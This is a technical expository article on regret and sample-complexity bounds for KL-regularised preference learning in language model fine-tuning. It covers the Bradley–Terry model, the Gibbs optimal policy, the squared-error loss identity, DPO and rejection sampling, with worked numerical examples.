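# Regret bounds for KL-regularised preference learning in language model fine-tuning

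## Fine-tuning from comparisons as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A learning algorithm uses many such choices to fit a reward function, which estimates how much people value each response, and then adjusts the model so that its responses receive a high reward. Most versions also penalise the model for moving away from what it was before this stage, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

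While the reward estimate is still rough, the model gives worse answers than a model tuned to people's true preferences would. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls over all rounds, and a regret bound is an upper limit on that sum. In classical problems of this kind, which have no KL penalty, even the best algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds in the worst case. With the penalty, regret can grow logarithmically, as theorists established only in 2025.

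### One round of learning

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reduce the procedure to a short loop:

1. A prompt $x$ arrives, at random, from a fixed distribution of prompts $d_0$.
2. The current model writes one response, $a^1$, and the original model writes another, $a^2$.
3. A person picks one of the two. The label $y$ is 1 if the choice is $a^1$ and 0 if it is $a^2$.
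4. The algorithm refits the reward estimate to all the comparisons so far.
5. The model that is best under the new estimate, penalty included, becomes the current model.

In this setting a language model is a *policy* $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(a|x)$ to every possible response $a$ given a prompt $x$. The original model is the *reference policy* $\pi_0$, usually the checkpoint produced by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The learning problem is a *contextual bandit*, in which the prompt is the context, the response is the action, and nothing the learner does in one round affects which prompt comes next. That last condition fails in multi-turn conversations, which need a more general formulation.

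### From choices to rewards

People are asked to compare responses for practical reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Their labellers chose the best of four responses, whereas the theory mostly uses pairs.

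A choice says which response won and nothing about the margin, so the theory needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a true reward function $r^*$ exists and that

$$P(a^1 \text{ beats } a^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a^1) - r^*(x,a^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Many of the theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, so even the best response loses to the worst at least 27% of the time. That is a lot of noise, but human labels are noisy too. When Ziegler and his co-authors labelled the same four-way comparisons, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model treats all such disagreement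 as random variation around one shared reward function, even when people disagree because they want different things.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level. This is harmless because two reward functions that differ by such a shift also have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

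The standard way to estimate the reward is maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate $r$ under which the observed labels were most probable. Formally it maximises

$$\sum_i \Big[ y_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i^1) - r(x_i,a_i^2)\big) + (1-y_i)\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i^2) - r(x_i,a_i^1)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose that 100 people compare the same two responses and 70 prefer the first. The estimated reward difference is $\log(70/30) \approx 0.85$, with a standard error of about 0.22. Halving the error takes four times the data, so reducing it to 0.11 requires 400 labels. Most of the older bounds are based on this ordinary statistical rate.

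Almost every response a language model writes is new, so the learner can't tally votes separately for every pair of responses. It has to generalise using a class of candidate reward functions, and the theorems generally assume that the true one is in the class. In practice the learned reward function is a neural network, typically the language model itself with a final layer that outputs a single number. The simplest version studied in theory is the *linear reward model* $r_\theta(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of the prompt and response and $\theta$ is the vector of weights to learn. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, interpret $\phi$ as the pretrained network without its last layer. They also note that developers usually go on training the features, which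 the linear model keeps fixed.

### The penalty and the objective

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of a policy from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a|x)\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)},$$

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses that the new policy gives. It is zero when the policies agree. This is the "reverse" direction; the forward direction averages over the responses of $\pi_0$. The regularised objective is expected reward minus the penalty:

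$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[r^*(x,a)] - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\Big].$$

The parameter $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight, so a small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. An example with one prompt and two possible responses shows the trade-off. The good response has reward 1, the bad one has reward 0, and the reference policy produces each with probability 1/2.

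| Probability of the good response | Expected reward | KL | J at η = 1 | J at η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.620 | 0.720 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.607 | 0.781 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.307 | 0.931 |

With the strong penalty, the best policy gives the good response only 73% of the time, and a policy that always gives it scores worse than the original model. With the weak penalty, the best policy gives the good response almost always. In general, the best policy is a *Gibbs policy*, proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(\eta r^*)$, which keeps some probability on every response that $\pi_0$ could give.

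The KL penalty can leave a model giving the bad response a quarter of the time, but it is useful mostly because the learner never sees the true reward. Ziegler and his co-authors used it to keep the policy varied and within the range of text on which the reward estimate is valid. In their style tasks the penalty was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold type or emoji because they happen to raise the learned reward.

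Papers differ in how they write the weight of the penalty. Wu and colleagues write it as $1/\eta$, as above, and so do Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use $\eta$ for the weight itself, so a small $\eta$ means a weak penalty in their paper and a strong one here. Papers closer to engineering mostly write the weight as $\beta$. A weight of $\beta = 0.1$ is $\eta = 10$ in the convention used here.

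### Fitting the policy directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the form of the Gibbs policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward as $\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, that term cancels. It is the one part of the expression that is expensive to compute, because it involves a sum over all possible responses. What remains is a likelihood in the policy's own probabilities. For a preferred response $a_w$ and a rejected one $a_l$ the loss is

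$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\log\tfrac{\pi(a_w|x)}{\pi_0(a_w|x)} - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\log\tfrac{\pi(a_l|x)}{\pi_0(a_l|x)}\Big),$$

averaged over the dataset. Each training step raises the probability of $a_w$ and lowers that of $a_l$, with the most weight on pairs that the policy's implied reward puts in the wrong order. The aim is the same as in the two-stage procedure, but the errors from limited data need not be. According to *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, which analyses linear rewards and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, the error bound for the two-stage route depends on the dimension of the reward class and the bound for DPO on the dimension of the policy class. When the reward is the simpler object and data are scarce, fitting a reward first has the better guarantee.

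### Regret and sample complexity

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises $J$ and $\pi_t$ the learner's policy in round $t$. The regularised regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big).$$

This definition measures the shortfall in $J$, which includes the penalty, so it compares the learner with the best policy near $\pi_0$ and ignores the reward that a policy further away might have earned. It counts only the policy behind the first response and leaves out the second, which comes from $\pi_0$ in the loop above. The reference policy falls short of $\pi^*$ by the same amount every round, so counting it would make regret grow in proportion to $T$ whatever the learner did. The definition suits a company that pays labellers to read both responses and cares about the model it is building. It suits a live service less well, because users have to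 read the second response too.

*Sample complexity* is the number of comparisons the learner needs before it can output a policy whose $J$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Every comparison counts equally, regardless of the quality of the responses being compared.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) converts a regret bound into a sample complexity bound by averaging. If we run the algorithm for $T$ rounds and output one of the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ at random, the expected shortfall is $\mathrm{Regret}(T)/T$. Averaging the policies' probabilities instead does at least as well, because the KL divergence is convex. If regret is at most $c\log T$, the shortfall is at most $c\log T/T$, which drops below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ is about $c/\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor. If regret is at most $c\sqrt{T}$, the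 shortfall is at most $c/\sqrt{T}$, and reaching $\varepsilon$ takes $c^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

The gap between these rates widens with the amount of data. At 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 and $\log T$ is about 9; at a million rounds, they are 1,000 and about 14. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes ten times as many comparisons under a $1/\varepsilon$ rate and a hundred times as many under $1/\varepsilon^2$. But constant factors can outweigh these differences in growth. A bound of $50\log T$ stays above a bound of $\sqrt{T}$ until roughly 420,000 rounds, and the largest experiments of Ziegler and his co-authors used 60,000 comparisons. The constants in the logarithmic bounds depend on $\eta$, sometimes exponentially, and on measures of how rich the class of reward functions is.

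The classical lower bounds of $\sqrt{T}$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ apply to learners that maximise reward without a penalty. The logarithmic bounds are consistent with them because the penalty changes both the objective and how the learner's shortfall is measured.

### Measuring the class of reward functions

Two measures of richness appear in nearly every theorem. The first is the *covering number*, which Zhao et al. (2024) define as the smallest number $N$ of functions such that every candidate reward lies within $\epsilon$ of one of them, at every prompt and response. Bounds contain $\log N$ because the learner must rule out all the wrong candidates at once, and the data needed to do so grow with the logarithm of their number. A million distinct candidates contribute a factor of about 14. For a linear model with $d$ features, whose weight and feature vectors have length at most 1, $\log N$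 is at most $d\log(1+2/\epsilon)$. With 1,000 features and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 5,300.

The covering number ignores the order in which data arrive, and a learner that chooses its own data needs a measure that does not. That is the job of the *eluder dimension*. Take two candidates $R_1$ and $R_2$ that nearly agree on everything seen so far. How far apart can they be on the next response? Write $\Delta = R_1 - R_2$ for their disagreement. The modern definition compares the squared disagreement on the new response with the total on the old ones, and takes the worst case over all pairs of candidates. The result is the square of an uncertainty score $U_t$:

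$$U_t^2 = \sup_{\Delta}\;\frac{\Delta(x_t,a_t)^2}{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}\Delta(x_i,a_i)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator positive. The eluder dimension $d$ is the largest possible total of $\min(1, U_t^2)$ over $T$ rounds. Under comparison feedback, the difference in reward between the two responses takes the place of the reward of one, since labels reveal nothing else.

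Suppose, as a linear example, that every response has exactly one active feature, two candidates can differ by at most 1 on any feature, and $\lambda = 1$. The first response with a given feature contributes 1 to the total, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Each feature therefore contributes roughly the logarithm of the number of times it appears, and the total is of order $d\log T$, where $d$ is the number of features. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) gives the corresponding result that linear classes in general have an eluder dimension of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ under an older definition, which counts surprises without weighing their size.

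Outside such classes, the eluder dimension can be extremely large. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) point out that it is already exponential for a single ReLU neuron, the basic unit of many neural networks. A bound that depends on the eluder dimension may therefore be correct for a realistic reward model but give no useful guarantee with any feasible amount of data. The same notes show that a different algorithm can do better on the ReLU class, so a large eluder dimension does not necessarily make the problem intractable.

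### Where the comparisons come from

In the *offline* setting, the learner receives a fixed set of comparisons. Regret over rounds is not defined there, so the theorems bound sample complexity instead. In the *online* setting, the learner starts with no comparisons, and its current policy generates some of the responses that people compare. In the *hybrid* setting, the learner starts with an existing dataset and then collects more comparisons. Xiong and colleagues cite Llama 2 as an example, since Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept using them as it collected new ones.

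New comparisons help when the policy has moved to text that the old ones do not cover. Ziegler and his co-authors tested this by comparing online and offline collection. For summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with online collection 71% of the time. For continuing text in a given style, where 5,000 comparisons were enough for good results, the two methods performed about equally well. Even in the online runs, they trained the reward model before the first policy update and then only 19 more times, rather than after every label. Much of the theory allows for such infrequent updates by working in batches.

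### Before the penalty entered the theory

Researchers studied learning from pairwise choices before there were language models that could use it. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, trace the term "dueling bandits" to work by Yue and Joachims in 2009 and by Yue and colleagues in 2012. In this setting, the learner picks two options per round from a fixed list and sees which one wins. The usual regret averages the shortfalls of both options, so it stops growing only when the learner plays the best option against itself and stops gathering information. Many of these models assume no reward function, so preferences can be cyclic.

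Ziegler and his co-authors were using a KL penalty with human choices by 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. The first theory to follow left the penalty out. In January 2023, Zhu and colleagues studied the offline problem with a linear reward and judged a learner by the deterministic policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. They showed that a cautious version of maximum likelihood, which lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data barely cover, comes within about $\sqrt{d/n}$ of the best reward after $n$ comparisons, where $d$ is the number of features. It therefore needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. With plain maximum likelihood, the policy lost at least 0.1 in expected reward on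 some problems, however large $n$ was, because the estimated reward of a response that hardly appears in the data can be far too high, and a policy that always takes the maximum will then choose that response.

Xiong and colleagues objected in December 2023 that a deterministic optimum is the wrong target for a generative model. They noted that the policy that maximises a safety reward tends to refuse every question. They put the KL penalty into the objective, which made the optimal policy random and matched the theory to what developers were already optimising. However, their proofs still used the tools of ordinary bandit analysis. At one step they dropped a KL divergence term that could only reduce the loss, which left the comparison count at $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same as with no penalty.

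## The Gibbs policy and why reward errors cost their square

The faster rates depend on an exact formula for how much a policy loses when it is slightly wrong. Deriving it takes a few lines of algebra for a single prompt and involves no data or algorithm. The formula implies that halving a small error in the reward estimate cuts the loss to roughly a quarter.

### The optimal policy and the loss of every other policy

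Fix one prompt and write $r(a)$ for the true reward of response $a$. The objective averages $r(a)-\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$ over the responses that $\pi$ gives. Since $r(a)=\frac1\eta\log e^{\eta r(a)}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\frac1\eta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}.$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms $\pi_0(a)e^{\eta r(a)}$ do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total $Z$ turns them into probabilities:

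$$Z=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)},\qquad \pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}{Z}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the first formula leaves

$$J(\pi)=\frac1\eta\log Z-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the Gibbs policy $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser, and the best achievable value is $\frac1\eta\log Z$. Rearranging gives the loss of any other policy:

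$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

With many prompts, both sides become averages over $d_0$, and $Z$ depends on the prompt. For a language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so sampling from $\pi^*$ is a separate problem.

These results are not new. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 textbook by Zhang for the Gibbs solution, and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the loss identity as an auxiliary lemma. The identity holds for every policy, including those not derived from a reward estimate. If $\pi$ gives any probability to a response that $\pi_0$ never produces, both sides are infinite.

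One round's regret is therefore a divergence between two policies, so low regret is more informative here than in reward maximisation, where two policies can earn the same reward while behaving quite differently. Under the penalty, a policy with a small loss has to be close to $\pi^*$. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most $\sqrt{\eta\times\text{loss}/2}$. A loss of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1 at $\eta=2$ and to 0.5 at $\eta=50$, so the guarantee weakens as the penalty weakens.

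The identity also holds in problems with several steps, such as conversations, where the loss is the sum of the divergences from $\pi^*$ at each step, averaged over the states $\pi$ visits. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives this form for a fixed number of steps. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which later steps count for less, and traces it to work by Nachum and colleagues in 2017 and Mei and colleagues in 2020. Reinforcement learning theorists therefore knew the identity years before anyone used it to prove logarithmic regret for preference learning.

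### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, with $\pi_0=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$ and rewards $(0,\,0.5,\,1)$. The original model gives the best response least often. At $\eta=2$ the factors $e^{\eta r}$ are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying by $\pi_0$ gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to $Z\approx2.793$. Dividing by $Z$ gives

$$\pi^*\approx(0.179,\;0.292,\;0.529),\qquad \tfrac1\eta\log Z\approx0.514.$$

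The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.675 and a penalty of 0.161. Keeping the original model loses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)/2\approx0.164$. Always giving the best response loses $\log(1/0.529)/2\approx0.318$, nearly twice as much, because the added penalty for never giving the other two responses outweighs the extra reward.

The quantity $\frac1\eta\log Z$ acts as a softened maximum of the rewards. When $\eta$ is close to zero, it is about 0.35, the original model's average reward. It rises to 0.840 at $\eta=10$ and approaches 1, the highest reward, as the penalty vanishes.

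### From an error in the reward to a loss

A learner does not know $r$. Suppose its estimate is $r+\Delta$, where $\Delta(a)$ is the error on response $a$, and it uses the Gibbs policy $\hat\pi$ of that estimate. To find the loss, let the error grow gradually. For $s$ between 0 and 1, let $\pi_s$ be the Gibbs policy of $r+s\Delta$ and $Z_s$ its normalising constant. This path of policies starts at $\pi^*$ and ends at $\hat\pi$. By the identity, the loss at point $s$ is

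$$L(s)=\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\|\pi^*)=s\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[\Delta]-\frac1\eta\log\frac{Z_s}{Z_0}.$$

Two derivatives are enough to finish the calculation:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log Z_s=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[\Delta],\qquad \frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[\Delta]=\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta).$$

Differentiating the first term of $L$ gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[\Delta]+\eta s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)$, and the second term cancels the expectation. What remains is $L'(s)=\eta s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)$, so

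$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\eta\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)\,ds.$$

The weights $s$ integrate to one half, so the loss is $\eta/2$ times a weighted average of the error's variance under policies between the true optimum and the learned one. For small errors, the loss is close to $\frac\eta2\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\Delta)$. Doubling $\Delta$ quadruples this variance, so the loss grows with the square of the error.

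Suppose the learner in the example underestimates the third reward by 0.2, so that its estimates are $(0,\,0.5,\,0.8)$. Its policy is then about $(0.217,\,0.354,\,0.430)$, and it loses 0.0099. If it underestimates by only 0.1, it loses 0.0025, about a quarter as much. The variance formula predicts both losses well. Only one response has the wrong reward, so the variance is the squared error times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of that response. Since $p$ stays near one half along the whole path, the variance is about 0.01 for the larger error. The formula multiplies this by $\eta/2$, which is 1 here, so the predicted loss is also about 0.01.

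Later papers mostly use a slightly weaker statement, which Zhao and colleagues proved in November 2024 as Lemma 3.9 of *Sharp Analysis*. They followed the same path but used the mean value theorem instead of integrating. For some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\eta\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\gamma}(\Delta)\;\le\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2].$$

The printed lemma leaves $\gamma$ out of the equality, although $\gamma$ appears in the lemma's proof, and Wang and colleagues keep it throughout their own. The upper bound is correct either way, but it is somewhat loose. For the error of 0.2 it gives about 0.038, four times the true loss. Dropping $\gamma$, which is close to one half here, contributes a factor of about two, and replacing a variance with a mean square contributes the other. A constant factor of four hardly matters in proofs about growth rates, and standard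 regression theory bounds mean squared error directly.

The variance formula also limits how much the learner can improve on the original model, $\pi_0$. This model is the Gibbs policy of an estimate that gives every response a reward of zero, so its error is $-r$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 1/4, and $\pi_0$ falls short of the optimum by at most $\eta/8$, or 0.125 per round at $\eta=1$. Strong penalties (small $\eta$) therefore give low regret partly because the original model is already close to optimal.

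When the penalty is weak, a different bound limits the loss. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) shows that the Gibbs policy of any reward function with values between 0 and 1 has a KL divergence of at most $\eta$ from $\pi_0$. Its penalty is therefore at most 1 and its loss at most 2, even if the reward function is unrelated to the true one.

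### Why comparisons are enough

The constant that cannot be determined from comparisons does not affect the regret, because adding it to all the errors for a prompt leaves their variance unchanged. In the Gibbs policy, adding it to every reward multiplies each term $\pi_0(a)e^{\eta r(a)}$ by the same factor, which cancels after dividing by $Z$. Underestimating all three rewards by 0.2 therefore causes no regret. Underestimating only the first two by 0.2 has the same effect as overestimating only the third by 0.2, which causes a regret of 0.0096.

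Another way to write the variance makes the match with comparisons clearer. If $a$ and $a'$ are two independent draws from the same policy, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(a)-\Delta(a'))^2\big].$$

The loss depends only on errors in reward differences between pairs of responses, and reward differences are what the labels measure.

The mean-square bound does not have this property. If all three rewards are too low by 0.2, the bound is 0.08 even though the policy is already perfect. A proof for comparison feedback therefore has to remove the constant first. Zhao and colleagues do this when they extend their coverage condition from ratings to comparisons. They allow an arbitrary offset for each prompt and use a variance to measure disagreement between reward functions.

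### Reward maximisation and the limits of the square

A learner that maximises reward alone always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. Its policy stays the same while the errors are small, then switches abruptly when an error changes which estimate is highest. Suppose two responses have rewards 0.50 and 0.59, and the estimate for the better one is 0.1 too low. The learner picks the wrong response and loses 0.09. If the error is 0.01 and the rewards differ by 0.009, it loses 0.009. In the worst case, the loss shrinks only in proportion to the error.

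With the penalty at $\eta=2$, an error of 0.1 in one response's reward causes a loss of at most 0.0025, however close the two rewards are. The variance of a quantity that takes two values $\varepsilon$ apart is at most $\varepsilon^2/4$, so the loss is at most $\eta\varepsilon^2/8$.

This difference accounts for the two sample complexities, $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the error in an estimated reward difference. That halves the worst-case loss of a reward maximiser, but with the KL penalty, once the errors are small, it cuts the loss to about a quarter. The argument also assumes that the labels cover the responses whose errors matter.

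Reward maximisation is no worse on some problems. When the best response's reward exceeds the others by a fixed margin, errors smaller than that margin cause no regret. Repeating the three-response example with weaker penalties shows how the two cases connect. In each row, the learner underestimates the third reward by the amount shown.

| Penalty | Optimal probability of the third response | Loss, error 0.1 | Loss, error 0.2 | Loss, error 0.6 |
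|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 2 | 52.9% | 0.0025 | 0.0099 | 0.079 |
| η = 10 | 99.0% | 0.0010 | 0.0078 | 0.321 |
| η = 50 | over 99.99% | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.489 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

As $\eta$ grows, the optimum concentrates on the third response and the loss looks more like a step function of the error. At $\eta=10$, doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the loss by about eight. The formula still holds, but the variance changes along the path. It is tiny near $\pi^*$, which almost always gives one response, and rises as the policies further along the path start to split their probability between responses.

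Ji and colleagues saw the same concentration when they simulated a learning algorithm with five responses, random rewards and a million rounds. At small $\eta$, the learned policy stayed near the reference and approached the regularised optimum. As they raised $\eta$ from 2 to 50, the policy moved towards the one that always gives the best response.

If every reward error is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the variance of the errors is at most $\varepsilon^2$ and the loss is at most $\eta\varepsilon^2/2$. The older style of argument bounds the same loss by $2\varepsilon$, so the squared bound is smaller only when $\varepsilon$ is below $4/\eta$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible error meets this condition at $\eta=2$, but at $\eta=100$ the errors have to be under 0.04.

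Ji and colleagues show that this change comes from the problem itself and not just from the proofs. They take $K$ responses, a uniform reference policy and two reward functions. Response 1 has reward $g$ under both functions. A second response has reward 0 under the first function and $2g$ under the second, and the rest have reward 0 under both. A learner that cannot tell the two functions apart must choose one policy for both. When $\eta g$ is small, the best such policy has a total loss across the two functions of order $\eta g^2/K$. The factor $1/K$ arises because a nearly uniform policy rarely gives the response whose reward is uncertain. Once $\eta g$ exceeds about $2\log K$, the total loss is at least $g/2$, as in a problem with almost no penalty.

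The $2\varepsilon$ bound comes from the first proofs to include the penalty, which discarded a KL term and kept only

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta].$$

They then bounded the two averages separately. Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute the slow rate to the discarded KL terms, but the example suggests that bounding the averages separately contributes more. Applying the loss identity to the estimated reward shows that the discarded term is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)/\eta$, which is second order. For the error of 0.2, discarding it raises the bound from 0.0099 to 0.0199, and bounding the averages separately then raises it to 0.19. The averages nearly cancel because the penalty keeps $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ nearly the same, and a proof that bounds them separately loses this cancellation.

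### Which responses the error is averaged over

The squared-error bound averages the error over responses from $\pi_\gamma$, a policy partway between the true optimum and the learned one. Because $\pi_\gamma$ depends on the true reward, the learner can't sample from it, and the learner's data come from some other policy.

Wang and colleagues bridge the gap using the fact that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of a response under a Gibbs policy is within a factor $e^\eta$ of its probability under $\pi_0$. The probabilities under any two Gibbs policies are therefore within a factor $e^{2\eta}$ of each other, and so are the mean squared errors measured under them. This factor is a tolerable 7.4 at $\eta=1$ but nearly half a billion at $\eta=10$.

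Errors that all have the same sign avoid the exponential factor. If the estimate is never too low on any response, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss is at most $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta^2]$, where the average is over the learned policy's own responses. An online learner can collect these responses, and adding an uncertainty bonus to the estimate makes the errors one-sided. For estimates that are never too high, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a corresponding bound for problems with several steps, with the average taken over the behaviour of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. A learner with a fixed dataset then needs data that cover what $\pi^*$ would do, but doesn't need data on responses that $\pi^*$ would rarely give.

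## Drawing samples from the Gibbs policy

In each round, the learner replaces its current model with the best policy for the latest reward estimate. For this step, Xiong and colleagues assume a *policy improvement oracle*, an idealised procedure that takes any reward function and returns its exact Gibbs policy for every prompt. The regret proofs use this oracle in every round and ignore its running time. No practical procedure produces the exact Gibbs policy for a language model, so developers approximate it.

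### Why ordinary text generation is not enough

Comparing the probabilities of two responses under the Gibbs policy is easy because $Z$ cancels from their ratio, but finding the probability of a single response requires $Z$, which is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the sum has about $10^{470}$ terms for responses of 100 tokens alone.

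A language model avoids sums of this size by writing one token at a time. The Gibbs policy has a token-by-token form too:

$$\pi^*(w\mid x,\text{prefix})\;\propto\;\pi_0(w\mid x,\text{prefix})\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\eta r}\mid x,\text{prefix},w\big].$$

Here $w$ is the next token. The expectation is an average over all the ways $\pi_0$ might finish the text after $w$, and ordinary generation never computes it.

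Suppose $\pi_0$ starts its answer with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "Yes", 10% of continuations have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. After "No", every continuation has reward 0.5. The Gibbs policy starts with "Yes" 42% of the time at $\eta=1$ and 94% of the time at $\eta=10$, because the rare continuations with reward 1 come to dominate the average of the exponentiated reward. Sampling the first word correctly therefore requires accounting for the rewards of the continuations that could follow it.

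The difficulty remains even when the reward function is simple. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) consider a language model in which only the last layer is trainable. Even when the reward is linear in that layer's features, the future-value factor need not have a matching form, and there may be no setting of the weights that reproduces the Gibbs policy token by token.

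### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling accepts or rejects whole responses, so it needs neither $Z$ nor the future value. Let $R$ be the highest reward of any response to the prompt.

1. The original model writes a response $a$.
2. The sampler accepts it with probability $e^{-\eta(R-r(a))}$.
3. After a rejection, the sampler starts again.

The probability of drawing and then accepting $a$ is $\pi_0(a)e^{\eta r(a)}/e^{\eta R}$, which is proportional to the Gibbs probability, so the accepted responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly. Summing over all responses gives an acceptance rate of $Z/e^{\eta R}$. In the earlier example with three responses and $\eta=2$, this is $2.793/7.389$, or 38%.

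Xiong and colleagues write the acceptance rate as $e^{-\eta g}$, where $g$ is the gap between the highest reward and the softened average $\frac1\eta\log Z$. With a gap of 1 and $\eta=10$, the rate is $e^{-10}$, which they give as about 0.00004. The model therefore has to generate about 22,000 responses, on average, for each one the sampler accepts.

They describe $g$ more loosely as the gap between an average sample and the best one. With the ordinary average, the formula gives only a lower bound on the acceptance rate, which can be far below the true rate. In the three-response example at $\eta=10$, the average reward is 0.65 below the best, so the formula gives 0.15%. The true rate is 20%, because $\pi_0$ gives the best response a fifth of the time. Rejection sampling becomes impractical only when the original model hardly ever writes anything close to the best response, which is a realistic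 concern for long texts and a weak penalty.

### A chain of intermediate policies

To raise the acceptance rate, Xiong and colleagues propose moving from $\pi_0$ to the target through a sequence of Gibbs policies with increasing $\eta$. Samples from one policy serve as proposals for the next, which is only slightly more concentrated. In their example, if 11 steps had equal acceptance rates, each rate would be $e^{-10/11}$, or 40%. Their rule for choosing the number of steps always keeps the rate above $e^{-1}$, about 0.367.

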